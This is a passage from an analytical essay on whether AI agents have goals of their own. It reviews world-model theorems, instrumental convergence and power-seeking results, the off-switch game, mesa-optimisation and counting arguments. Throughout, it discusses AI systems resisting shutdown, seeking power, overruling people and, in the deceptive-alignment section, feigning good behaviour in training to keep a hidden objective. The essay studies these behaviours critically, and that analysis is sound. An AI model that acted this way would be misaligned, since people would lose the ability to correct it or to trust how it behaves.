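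Planning also has drawbacks. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that the methods used in poker need an explicit model of the game while they run. Given such a model, planning can require little computing power. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a program for a version of chess in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro relies entirely on search during play, uses an ordinary chess program's scoring of positions, and reached superhuman strength on consumer hardware. Streets and offices, unlike card and board games, don't come with exact rules that a programmer can copy into the machine.

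### Robots that do not plan

The roboticist Rodney Brooks concluded that robots could do without an internal model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Their control systems consisted of layers, each of which connected sensors directly to movement. If one layer turns a robot away from anything close and another steers it towards open space, the robot will weave between desks and out through a door as though it wanted to leave the room. Brooks held that such a robot contains only competing activities, and that observers attribute central control to it.

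Brooks's robots are physical counterexamples to premise 2, because he rejected any explicit representation of goals inside the machine. Unlike the tiger controller, they coped with surroundings that nobody had fully described. Critics thought he rejected all internal representation, but a later historical study, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that a robot may contain partial models of the world.

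Wandering through offices is a modest skill, however. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to how far a creature without concepts can go. Kirsh (1991) put the doubt into a title, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*

Learning by imitation has since produced more capable robots without a hand-written planner. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is a neural network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movement commands. It learned from web text and images and from recordings of people controlling robots. Those people had goals, but the training rewarded the network only for matching their actions.

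A network like this is a less clear counterexample than the tiger controller. Anyone can read the controller's five nodes and see that they contain no goal, but nobody can check billions of weights that way. Copying people who pursue goals might lead a network to encode goals too, and researchers have found signs of planning inside some trained networks. RT-2 still shows that engineers can get skilled control without writing a reward function or a planner.

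### Why general agents must contain a model of the world

Robots like RT-2 follow many different instructions, whereas the tiger controller can do only one thing. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its world works, whether or not anyone built a model into it.

Their theorem concerns a world with finitely many states, any of which the agent can eventually reach from any other. The agent always sees the current state, and the probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent is a policy that receives a goal as well as the history so far. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times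 the best possible chance. Anyone who can query such a policy can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.075. Reducing this limit tenfold requires goals about a hundred times as deep.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a delivery robot presses the call button of a lift, and the lift arrives within a minute with probability P. Somebody gives the robot the goal of pressing the button on 100 separate occasions and getting either at most r prompt arrivals or more than r. Its first action must commit it to one outcome, say by turning left for "at most r" or right for "more than r". When r is 0, "more than r" is nearly certain to succeed, so a competent robot turns right. When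 r is 100, it turns left. In between, an ideal robot switches where the two outcomes are about equally likely. If it first turns left when r reaches 70, P must be close to 0.7.

An imperfect robot may choose wrongly when the two bets are nearly equal, so the questioner can locate the switching point only approximately. By repeating the procedure for every state and action, the questioner can build a complete model of how the world responds using only the robot's choices.

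Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because they failed some goals completely at every depth. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, as for the child behind the parked van, then with the same n and δ the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times P. An agent could meet the theorem's standard without having learned anything about the child. The possible error shrinks to the size of P only at a depth of about 2,200.

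The theorem also does not apply to every skilled agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in the next step need not contain any model, and that nobody can recover one from its choices. The theorem does not cover the tiger controller either, because that controller acts over a longer horizon but serves only one goal. The counterexamples to premise 2 therefore still hold, but the result limits how general such systems can become without learning about the world.

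Even a general agent may not use its model to plan. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model. A table listing a good action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem, without ever predicting anything.

### Random choices and hidden states

This theorem covers only agents that see everything and never act at random, but the argument under test concerns agents with incomplete information. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. An agent that chooses at random can hedge between the two bets, so the proof uses the point at which one first action becomes more likely than the other. This works only if δ is below one half, since an agent allowed to fall further short could toss a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The estimate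 is also less precise. For goals of depth 201, with P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.08, compared with 0.05 under the original theorem.

The extension to incomplete information is weaker than it looks. It applies even when every state looks the same to the agent, so that the agent can never find out where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals in the proof have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can move at random and still have the best possible chance of success, so it needs knowledge only to pick the better bet at the start.

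These goals also refer to the true states of the world, so the agent may reach one without knowing it. If the goals referred instead to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result may also fail if the agent must act quickly. Since a driverless car must act on what its sensors show and has very little time, the extended theorem gives only limited support for claims about what such a car must contain.

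### The goal as an input

In both theorems, someone outside the agent supplies the goal. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Their method recovers the model from a policy and a goal. It cannot reveal any goal of the agent's own, because the person querying the agent chooses the goal each time.

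The theorems give premise 2 some support. An agent that succeeds at many incompatible goals has to act differently depending on the goal, so something inside it must register which goal it was given and affect what it does. This is close to what the represented-goal account requires. But the registered goal is one the agent was assigned, like the dial setting on the tiger device.

The theorems do not rule out an agent having goals of its own either. Many of the subgoals in the proofs require only that the agent eventually reach a given state. A delivery robot could spend an hour collecting keys between presses of the lift button and still count as optimal, provided it always came back.

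## Subgoals that follow from an assigned goal

If a delivery robot collects keys between lift calls, its assigned goal does not explain that behavior. But its assigned goal may lead it to do many other things that nobody asked for, such as finding out which entrance is open or recharging before a long trip. Such subgoals can arise without any flaw in training, but they presuppose an agent with a goal, so they cannot support premise 2.

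### How uncertainty creates subgoals

Suppose the robot has to take a parcel into a building whose front door is sometimes locked. Going straight to the front door takes 4 minutes, but if that door is locked, the robot needs another 10 minutes to go round to the back. A path through the courtyard takes 5 minutes to either door, and from there the robot can see which one is open. If the front door is locked with probability p, the direct route takes 4 + 10p minutes on average, so the courtyard path is faster when p is above 0.1. If the front door were certain to be open, the direct route would be faster. Although its designers asked only for fast delivery, a robot that takes the courtyard path gathers information, as the agent in the tiger problem does by listening, and keeps both doors within reach.

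The robot also has to stay able to act. If every trip used exactly 30% of the battery, it could set off with 30%, but if one trip in twenty uses 45%, it has a reason to carry a reserve that it will seldom need. However, the need to stay able to act does not depend on uncertainty in the way the courtyard detour does. A robot that knew someone was about to switch it off mid-delivery would have at least as much reason to prevent it as one that only suspected it.

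### Instrumental convergence

Some subgoals serve so many goals that an observer might predict them without knowing an agent's main goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. The robot has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games. It also has reason to get money, which would buy chess books and tutors, and to resist an engineer who wants it to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and expects agents to act on them unless something explicitly counters them.

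In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as survival, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, whatever they want from life, but nobody would normally say that they have a drive to do it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly argued in Scientific American that a machine would want to preserve itself because a robot sent for coffee cannot fetch it if it is dead, not because the wish is innate or people put it there.

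A goal gives a system a reason to protect itself only if the system can predict its own shutdown and has some action available that would prevent it. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves it searches. Similarly, the Stratego program Ataraxos plans toward a goal, but no move in Stratego can prevent someone from turning the program off. An agent that can run commands on the computer that hosts it comes much closer to meeting both conditions than a game program does.

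*AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes two readings of Omohundro's thesis. The weak reading is that an AI system of ordinary design could end up with such drives, and the strong reading is that it very likely would. The chess robot is good evidence for the weak reading, but the strong reading requires some way of counting goals.

### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider a world with finitely many states and ask for what share of possible reward functions a given action is optimal.

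An agent at a fork can go left to one final state, or right to a junction that leads to three others. The agent stays in its final state forever, so in the long run only the reward there matters. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest one, so going right is optimal in three cases out of four. With 99 final states on the right, it would be optimal in 99 cases out of 100.

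The rewards need not be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the 9 on the right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if one branch's long-run options include a copy of the other's, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller.

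They define the *power* of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could get from there, across the possible reward functions. If each final state's reward is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the single final state on the left has a power of 1/2. The junction on the right has a power of 3/4, which is the average value of the highest of three draws.

In this model, shutdown is a final state that the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run possibilities. A patient agent should therefore avoid the ghost under most reward functions, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's usual score. An agent that maximizes only its next reward has no such tendency, because when it chooses between two next states, each is equally likely to have the higher reward.

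In this result, the observer does not know which reward function the agent has, but the agent sees the state of the world and follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partially observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to hold in these cases too. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a version of the result for policies that are slightly worse than optimal, but neither result shows what training will produce.

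Designers choose reward functions deliberately, not at random. An engineer who wants a robot to deliver one parcel and then switch itself off can give the highest reward to exactly that. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose well, but suspect that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to find. The number of final states also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If the model treats being switched off in three different rooms as three final states, and staying on also leads to three, a randomly chosen reward function is equally likely to favour either option.

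The theorem also doesn't imply that anything inside the agent represents survival or power. A compiled policy could be optimal and steer away from the off switch whenever it can without representing a reason to do so, just as the five-node tiger controller listens without representing a reason for listening. On the represented-goal account, such a policy has no subgoal of staying on, though this may not matter to people who want to switch it off.

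### Having power and pursuing it

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something may be useful to have but not rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to invent new technology first, since that would delay the milk.

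Gallow grants for the sake of argument that such a machine would have desires, and that without careful design those desires would be like a random draw from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two options, desires drawn this way are equally likely to favour either. This is consistent with the three-in-four result, as one of Gallow's examples illustrates. Each day, an agent can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With five prizes, there are five plans, and any two are equally likely to be the better one. Four of the five begin with waiting, so the agent has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day.

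Gallow accepts a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but denies that this is a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Most of the possible plans start with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires that commits to a whole plan will probably play. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. This may count against self-improvement, since an agent can hardly predict what a cleverer version of itself would do.

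Gallow agrees with Bostrom about the remaining bias, which is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose the first prize. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it only one, so if the outcomes' values are random and independent, keeping them is better two times out of three. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligent machines would be catastrophic by default. A choice can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but most say neither.

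Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require even a bias towards keeping one's goals. On their account, an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about rationality, but the finality argument that Totschnig attacked still has force as a prediction about planners, because they evaluate every action by their current goal.

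Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that they will. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of gambles over final outcomes that it can choose from. If one position offers every gamble that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. Staying on usually gives a machine a wider range than being off, because it can either do nothing, which has roughly the same effect as being off, or do something else. Free information never narrows the range, since an agent can always ignore it.

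Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases the argument may not support any prediction. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome is certain to succeed in A but has a 5/6 chance in B. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in A and a 1/2 chance in B. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals therefore cannot tell which position it will prefer. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one agents with random goals are more likely to choose.

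The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and coming close to it is nearly as good. Tarsney's answer to the question in the title therefore depends on the agent's circumstances. Machines with a good chance of near-total control would have reason to seek it unless they already expected to do very well without it or the drawbacks were very large. Little can be predicted from the argument about machines among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things they may want. A machine seeking power also need not take it from people. In Tarsney's example, if each of several friends would accept any pizza topping that another suggested, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real systems will be anything like random.

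### The off-switch game

Uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a particular human, though it is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows which case it is will allow the good action and veto the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. In general, if U is the action's value to the human, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

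Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }

Here the two terms are 6 and 4, so Δ is 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting.

Waiting for the human benefits the robot only if the human's choice carries information about what is good for them. If the switch turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler does not.

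Suppose the human in the numerical example gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. If the robot's probability that the action is good is p, waiting is worth 10(p − ε). For any p above one half, the robot should wait only if ε is below 1 − p, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks it would be if it acted without waiting.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Human error rate above which the robot should act at once |
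|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The philosopher Sven Neth bases a reply on this weakness in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). In his example, an assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. Her answer might be misleading because the phone line is bad, or because people are not always honest about what they want, even with themselves.

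Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, which implies that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Neth points out that deferring to someone is different from learning from them, because a robot that defers must also obey. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Listening to her and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. Good's theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer to avoid free information, since evidence may mislead it. And no machine can be sure of updating exactly, because exact updating is too hard to compute in general.

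Neth thinks the deeper problem is that everything now depends on the robot's initial probabilities. Researchers turned to uncertain robots because nobody could write down a reward function that captures what people want, and writing down the right probabilities is presumably just as hard. Neth grants that a robot with sensible probabilities may be right to overrule someone, as the car is right to overrule the toddler. But a robot with strange probabilities would overrule people just as readily, perhaps about something irreversible.

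*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that even a robot assisting a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown if it has information that the human lacks. If only the robot has seen that an action is safe, it may serve the human better by acting than by waiting for the human to decide. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves more generally that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent *or cause* their shutdown button being pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways.

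The off-switch game shows that a robot's uncertainty about its goal can have the opposite effect from uncertainty about a locked door or a battery. In cases where the robot does wait, keeping the switch working is also a subgoal that nobody wrote down, and it follows from the assigned goal just as the coffee robot's reason to disable its switch does.

### When a subgoal disappears

An engineer who tells a robot to fetch coffee gives it a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The instruction doesn't mention this subgoal, which is unspecified in roughly the same way as a consequence of a contract that neither party thought of before signing. Someone who knew the assigned goal and the circumstances well enough could have worked it out in advance.

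The subgoal of staying on also depends on the robot's circumstances. If a second robot will finish the errand whenever someone switches off the first, the first no longer needs to stay on. A robot with staying on as a final goal would still resist being switched off. Bostrom limits the argument about preserving goals to final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals when it learns something new.

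The test is less conclusive under uncertainty. A robot that is 99% sure its replacement will do the job still gains a little by staying on, so weak resistance to shutdown would not prove that survival had become a final goal. Some assigned goals also make their subgoals useful indefinitely. Omohundro's chess robot has the goal of winning as many games as possible, so staying on always helps it win more.

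A subgoal can do as much harm as a final goal while it lasts, and an agent can overstep limits with no motive other than finishing its task. But engineers can remove a subgoal without changing the system's final goal, for example by providing a replacement robot. This works only if the system still pursues the subgoal for its original reason rather than out of habit. GPT-OSS-20B may have been acting out of habit when it fetched useless keys.

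## The argument that training produces objectives nobody wrote

If GPT-OSS-20B does have a habit of fetching keys, it picked up the habit in training, because nobody wrote it into the model. Premises 3 and 4 make the stronger claim that training can leave a system with a whole goal nobody wrote, and that this goal can differ from the intended one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) presented the version of this argument that later writers have defended or attacked.

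### Optimised and optimising

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is optimised for keeping lemonade in the bottle, because a designer compared possible shapes and chose one that worked, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search itself. This definition is stricter than the represented-goal account. A thermostat encodes a target temperature but doesn't search, so it isn't an optimiser either.

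Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible values for a network's weights. It often finds just a collection of useful rules of thumb, but it could also find a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the one with the best score. Such a network is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the score it uses is its *mesa-objective*. Engineers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever internal score happened to produce good results in training. After training ends, only the mesa-objective affects what the network does.

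Hubinger and colleagues call an as-if goal a "behavioural objective". An observer can infer it from behaviour alone, but must look inside the network to find a mesa-objective.

The main example is an agent that earns one point for reaching a door in a maze. In training, all the doors happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in every maze. Suppose the agent is then put in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. It may go to the door, or it may get lost, which would be incompetence. If it heads efficiently for the red object, it has learned a substitute for the intended goal.

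In this example the engineers rewarded exactly what they wanted, but the agent's mesa-objective differed from the training objective. Preventing that mismatch is the problem of *inner alignment*. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the training objective match what people want. If the engineers wanted the agent to leave the building but rewarded it for reaching any door, an agent that kept visiting cupboard doors would be following its training objective perfectly. Either kind of mismatch can make Premise 4 true.

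### Why training might favour search

Premise 3 needs a reason why training would produce a goal rather than a set of rules, since a system that follows rules can perform as well as one that plans. Rules are enough to play noughts and crosses well, but Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network could play chess well only by learning something like search.

They put the general idea into a toy model that measures optimisation in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates, so ten bits pick one policy out of 1,024. A system faces N kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning ready-made responses, but must then divide them among all N kinds of situation. Or it can build a search process that supplies x bits afresh in whatever situation comes up. Building that process costs f(x) bits.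 The amount of search that gives the most optimisation per situation is

x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x))/N + x ]

where argmax_x means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets largest, and f(x) cannot exceed P.

If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 100, where search uses the whole budget. A deadline can be added as a limit on x, because it restricts how much the system can search.

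| Kinds of situation (N) | Limit on x | Best x | Bits from tuning | Total per situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | None | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 99 | 109 |
| 1,000 | None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 |

With ten kinds of situation, search contributes almost nothing. With a hundred, it supplies 50 of the 125 bits, or only 10 of 109 if a deadline limits x to 10. The argument under test starts from a machine that acts in real time in a world full of surprises. In this model, training favours internal search more when there are more surprises and less when the machine must act quickly. With a thousand kinds of situation and a deadline, search supplies half of the total, but the total is so small that the system will probably perform badly.

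Hubinger and colleagues admit that many of the model's assumptions are questionable. Real situations have more in common than the model assumes. Braking for a child takes much the same rule in Lyon as in Leeds, so a system doesn't have to learn it separately for each city. The model also assumes that the amount of optimization needed to build search doesn't depend on N, that bits from tuning and from search add up, and that training finds the best mix of the two.

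The choice of x² also matters, because it means the first few bits of search require very little. If any search at all required 2,500 bits up front, search would give no advantage with a hundred kinds of situation. With the deadline, 900 bits up front would cancel the advantage.

Training could settle on rules of thumb even if a planner would have scored higher. It usually changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to improve the score, and a partly formed search algorithm may score no better than none at all.

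### Simplicity, memory and people

Training also favours search because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a very compact way to store a complicated policy. For example, a short program that solves any maze takes less space than a list of every turn in a huge one. If the pressure towards simplicity is strong enough, training could produce the general solver even though it used only one maze.

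A network that can save intermediate results also has more time to search before it must answer. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were thinking of networks that pass information from one step to the next. Today's language models can write pages of reasoning before they act, which serves the same purpose but takes too long for urgent decisions, such as how to steer a car that is about to reach a parked van.

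Training may also produce objectives when a network has to predict people. To predict what someone will do, the network may need to work out which action would best serve that person's aims, and it could reuse the same machinery to choose its own actions. This would apply even to a model that only learns to continue human text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likewise holds that mesa-optimisation can arise in next-word prediction and wherever else gradient descent, the usual method of training by small steps, adjusts a flexible model.

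Designers can weaken these pressures by keeping a system's tasks narrow or by supplying the search themselves, as chess programmers did. If they also write the objective for that search, premise 3 no longer applies. But if the system has to learn the objective from examples, it may still get that objective wrong in unfamiliar situations.

### Why the objective may be the wrong one

Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relation between the two objectives as follows, on the assumption that the network plans perfectly:

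θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Training selects a network by how well its policy performs on the training objective. The network selects that policy using an objective of its own, called the mesa-objective. Because training never scores the mesa-objective itself, it cannot distinguish between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour.

Even informative training data may not prevent unintended goals. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the agent is rewarded when the lamp lights. An engineer could tell from the timing that the reward is for the light, not for the button. But an agent that maximises button presses will behave exactly like one that maximises lamplight, so both will get the same reward.

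A cleaning robot can do well in training with an objective its designers did not intend. A robot that scored its plans by how often it swept a dusty floor would do well in training, then start scattering the dust so that it could sweep again. One whose objective was to collect dust in its bag might one day vacuum the soil out of a plant pot. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine a robot with the objective of reducing the amount of stuff in existence, which cleans properly only because it mistakenly predicts that cleaning destroys dirt. Better information would make this robot clean less well, and an observer could not identify its goal until its beliefs improved.

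Stand-ins can also be quicker to act on than the intended goal. A child whose only goal was to spread its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than avoiding pain. Deadlines therefore make a planner more likely to pursue a stand-in, although they also make training less likely to produce internal search.

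The obvious remedy is to train on situations in which the candidate objectives lead to different behavior, such as mazes with blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this gets exponentially harder as the intended objective gets more complex. An objective that takes 20 bits to describe has about a million shorter alternatives, and one that takes 30 bits has about a billion. These counts overstate the difficulty, since one well-chosen situation can eliminate many alternatives at once. For example, a single blue door counts against every objective that is only about redness.

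*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained model will almost surely miss its training objective, however well people specify it. The network may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample, and training stops before it reaches the best weights. These three errors add up to the gap between the trained model and a perfect one. The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that the model will be imperfect. A program that mislabels 1% of photographs misses its objective without pursuing a different one. To pursue a learned stand-in for the objective, a model would have to be competent at the wrong thing.

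### Deceptive alignment

A mesa-optimiser could also score well in training because its objective is different. Suppose a robot's objective is to reach corner B of a grid in as many runs as possible, while training rewards reaching corner A. There are two training runs, then three runs in which nobody changes the weights. If the robot goes to B at once, it reaches B only once, because training then replaces its objective, whereas going to A in both training runs lets it reach B in the three that follow. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. It requires an objective that extends beyond the next change to the weights, some model of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. This is the finality argument applied to training, and it assumes a planner that already has a long-term goal.

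### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, who co-wrote the power-seeking theorems, has argued that trained agents do not generally optimise reward, contrary to a common view that successful agents end up pursuing it. In the most common methods of reinforcement learning, reward is a number that controls how strongly training reinforces whatever computations led to an action. If someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the parts of the network that recognise and grab rubbish, but the robot won't necessarily start planning to press the button.

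Turner's argument is a good objection to the assumption that training copies the reward function into the agent. It is a much weaker objection to premises 3 and 4, which say that training doesn't do this. In the red-door maze, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching doors and for reaching red things, and Turner's argument gives no reason to expect the agent to end up pursuing doors. The argument does count against treating a match between the mesa-objective and the reward as the ideal, because the robot's owner wants a tidy street, not a robot that pursues its reward signal.

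According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum for AI researchers, Branwen disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Reward is plainly the target for a planner that calculates expected reward while it runs, like the one in the tiger problem. A training method that does no planning could also produce a network that plans. Turner has since accepted that language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce reasoning about it. But Turner still doesn't expect ordinary training to make language models pursue reward above all else.

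### Counting possible goals

If many objectives fit the same training, the intended one may seem unlikely. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, any of which could get the barn painted. Most likely, it would end up with a mixture of many such preferences.

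Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Nearly all the functions that get those 992 right give nonsense for the rest. If training were equally likely to pick any of them, the network would fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do generalise. Training could also reach the bad solutions. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, and often found them close to the networks that ordinary training produces.

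Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability if nothing is known to favour any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand: how likely is a line drawn at random across a circle, from edge to edge, to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside? The answer is 1/3 if "at random" means choosing the two ends evenly around the edge, 1/2 if it means choosing a point evenly along a radius and drawing the line through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if it means choosing the line's midpoint evenly within the circle. Likewise, the share of possible goals that are harmless depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

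One reader answered that goals friendly to people would make up a tiny share under almost any way of dividing up the possible goals. The post's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. The author still treats counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the counting resembles actual training.

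In the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger and others defended counting the ways to build each solution instead of the solutions themselves. Suppose a network has 100 bits of storage. If a table of memorised answers takes up 60 of them, the other 40 can hold anything, so 2⁴⁰ settings of the network contain the table. If a simple rule for addition takes up only 10 bits, 2⁹⁰ settings contain it, about a quadrillion times as many. This count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

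But it also changes the conclusion, which now depends on which objectives are simplest for a network rather than on how many there are. The simplest objective that fits the training may or may not be the intended one. For a network that receives images, "something red" might well be simpler than "a door", since doors come in many shapes. With addition, the intended rule is also the simple one. Counting objectives can't settle which of these cases is more typical. One participant noted that in a video game experiment, changing a few per cent of the training levels was enough to correct the agent's goal.

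Another participant argued that this reply fails for deceptive alignment, because almost any long-term goal gives a capable planner a reason to behave well in training, so good behaviour rules out hardly any of them. This is right, but only if the model already plans strategically and knows it is in training.

The researcher Joe Carlsmith made the same assumptions explicit in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He estimated a probability of about 25% that a model would engage in this kind of deception as part of a strategy for gaining power, assuming the model is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has trained on long real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope suggest a probability of 0.1% or less for scheming that arises spontaneously in future systems. The two estimates don't cover quite the same thing, but a difference this large shows how little the theoretical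 arguments constrain them.

### Whether networks have separable goals

Counting goals makes the most sense if a network has something like a "goal slot", whose contents could change while the machinery for achieving goals stayed the same. Carlsmith used this image to describe other people's analyses, and Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce one. A system that can pursue any goal equally well has to keep information its present task doesn't need and do without shortcuts that would help with that task. They think that networks learn many context-dependent rules of thumb, and that "goal" is a label observers put on the resulting behaviour.

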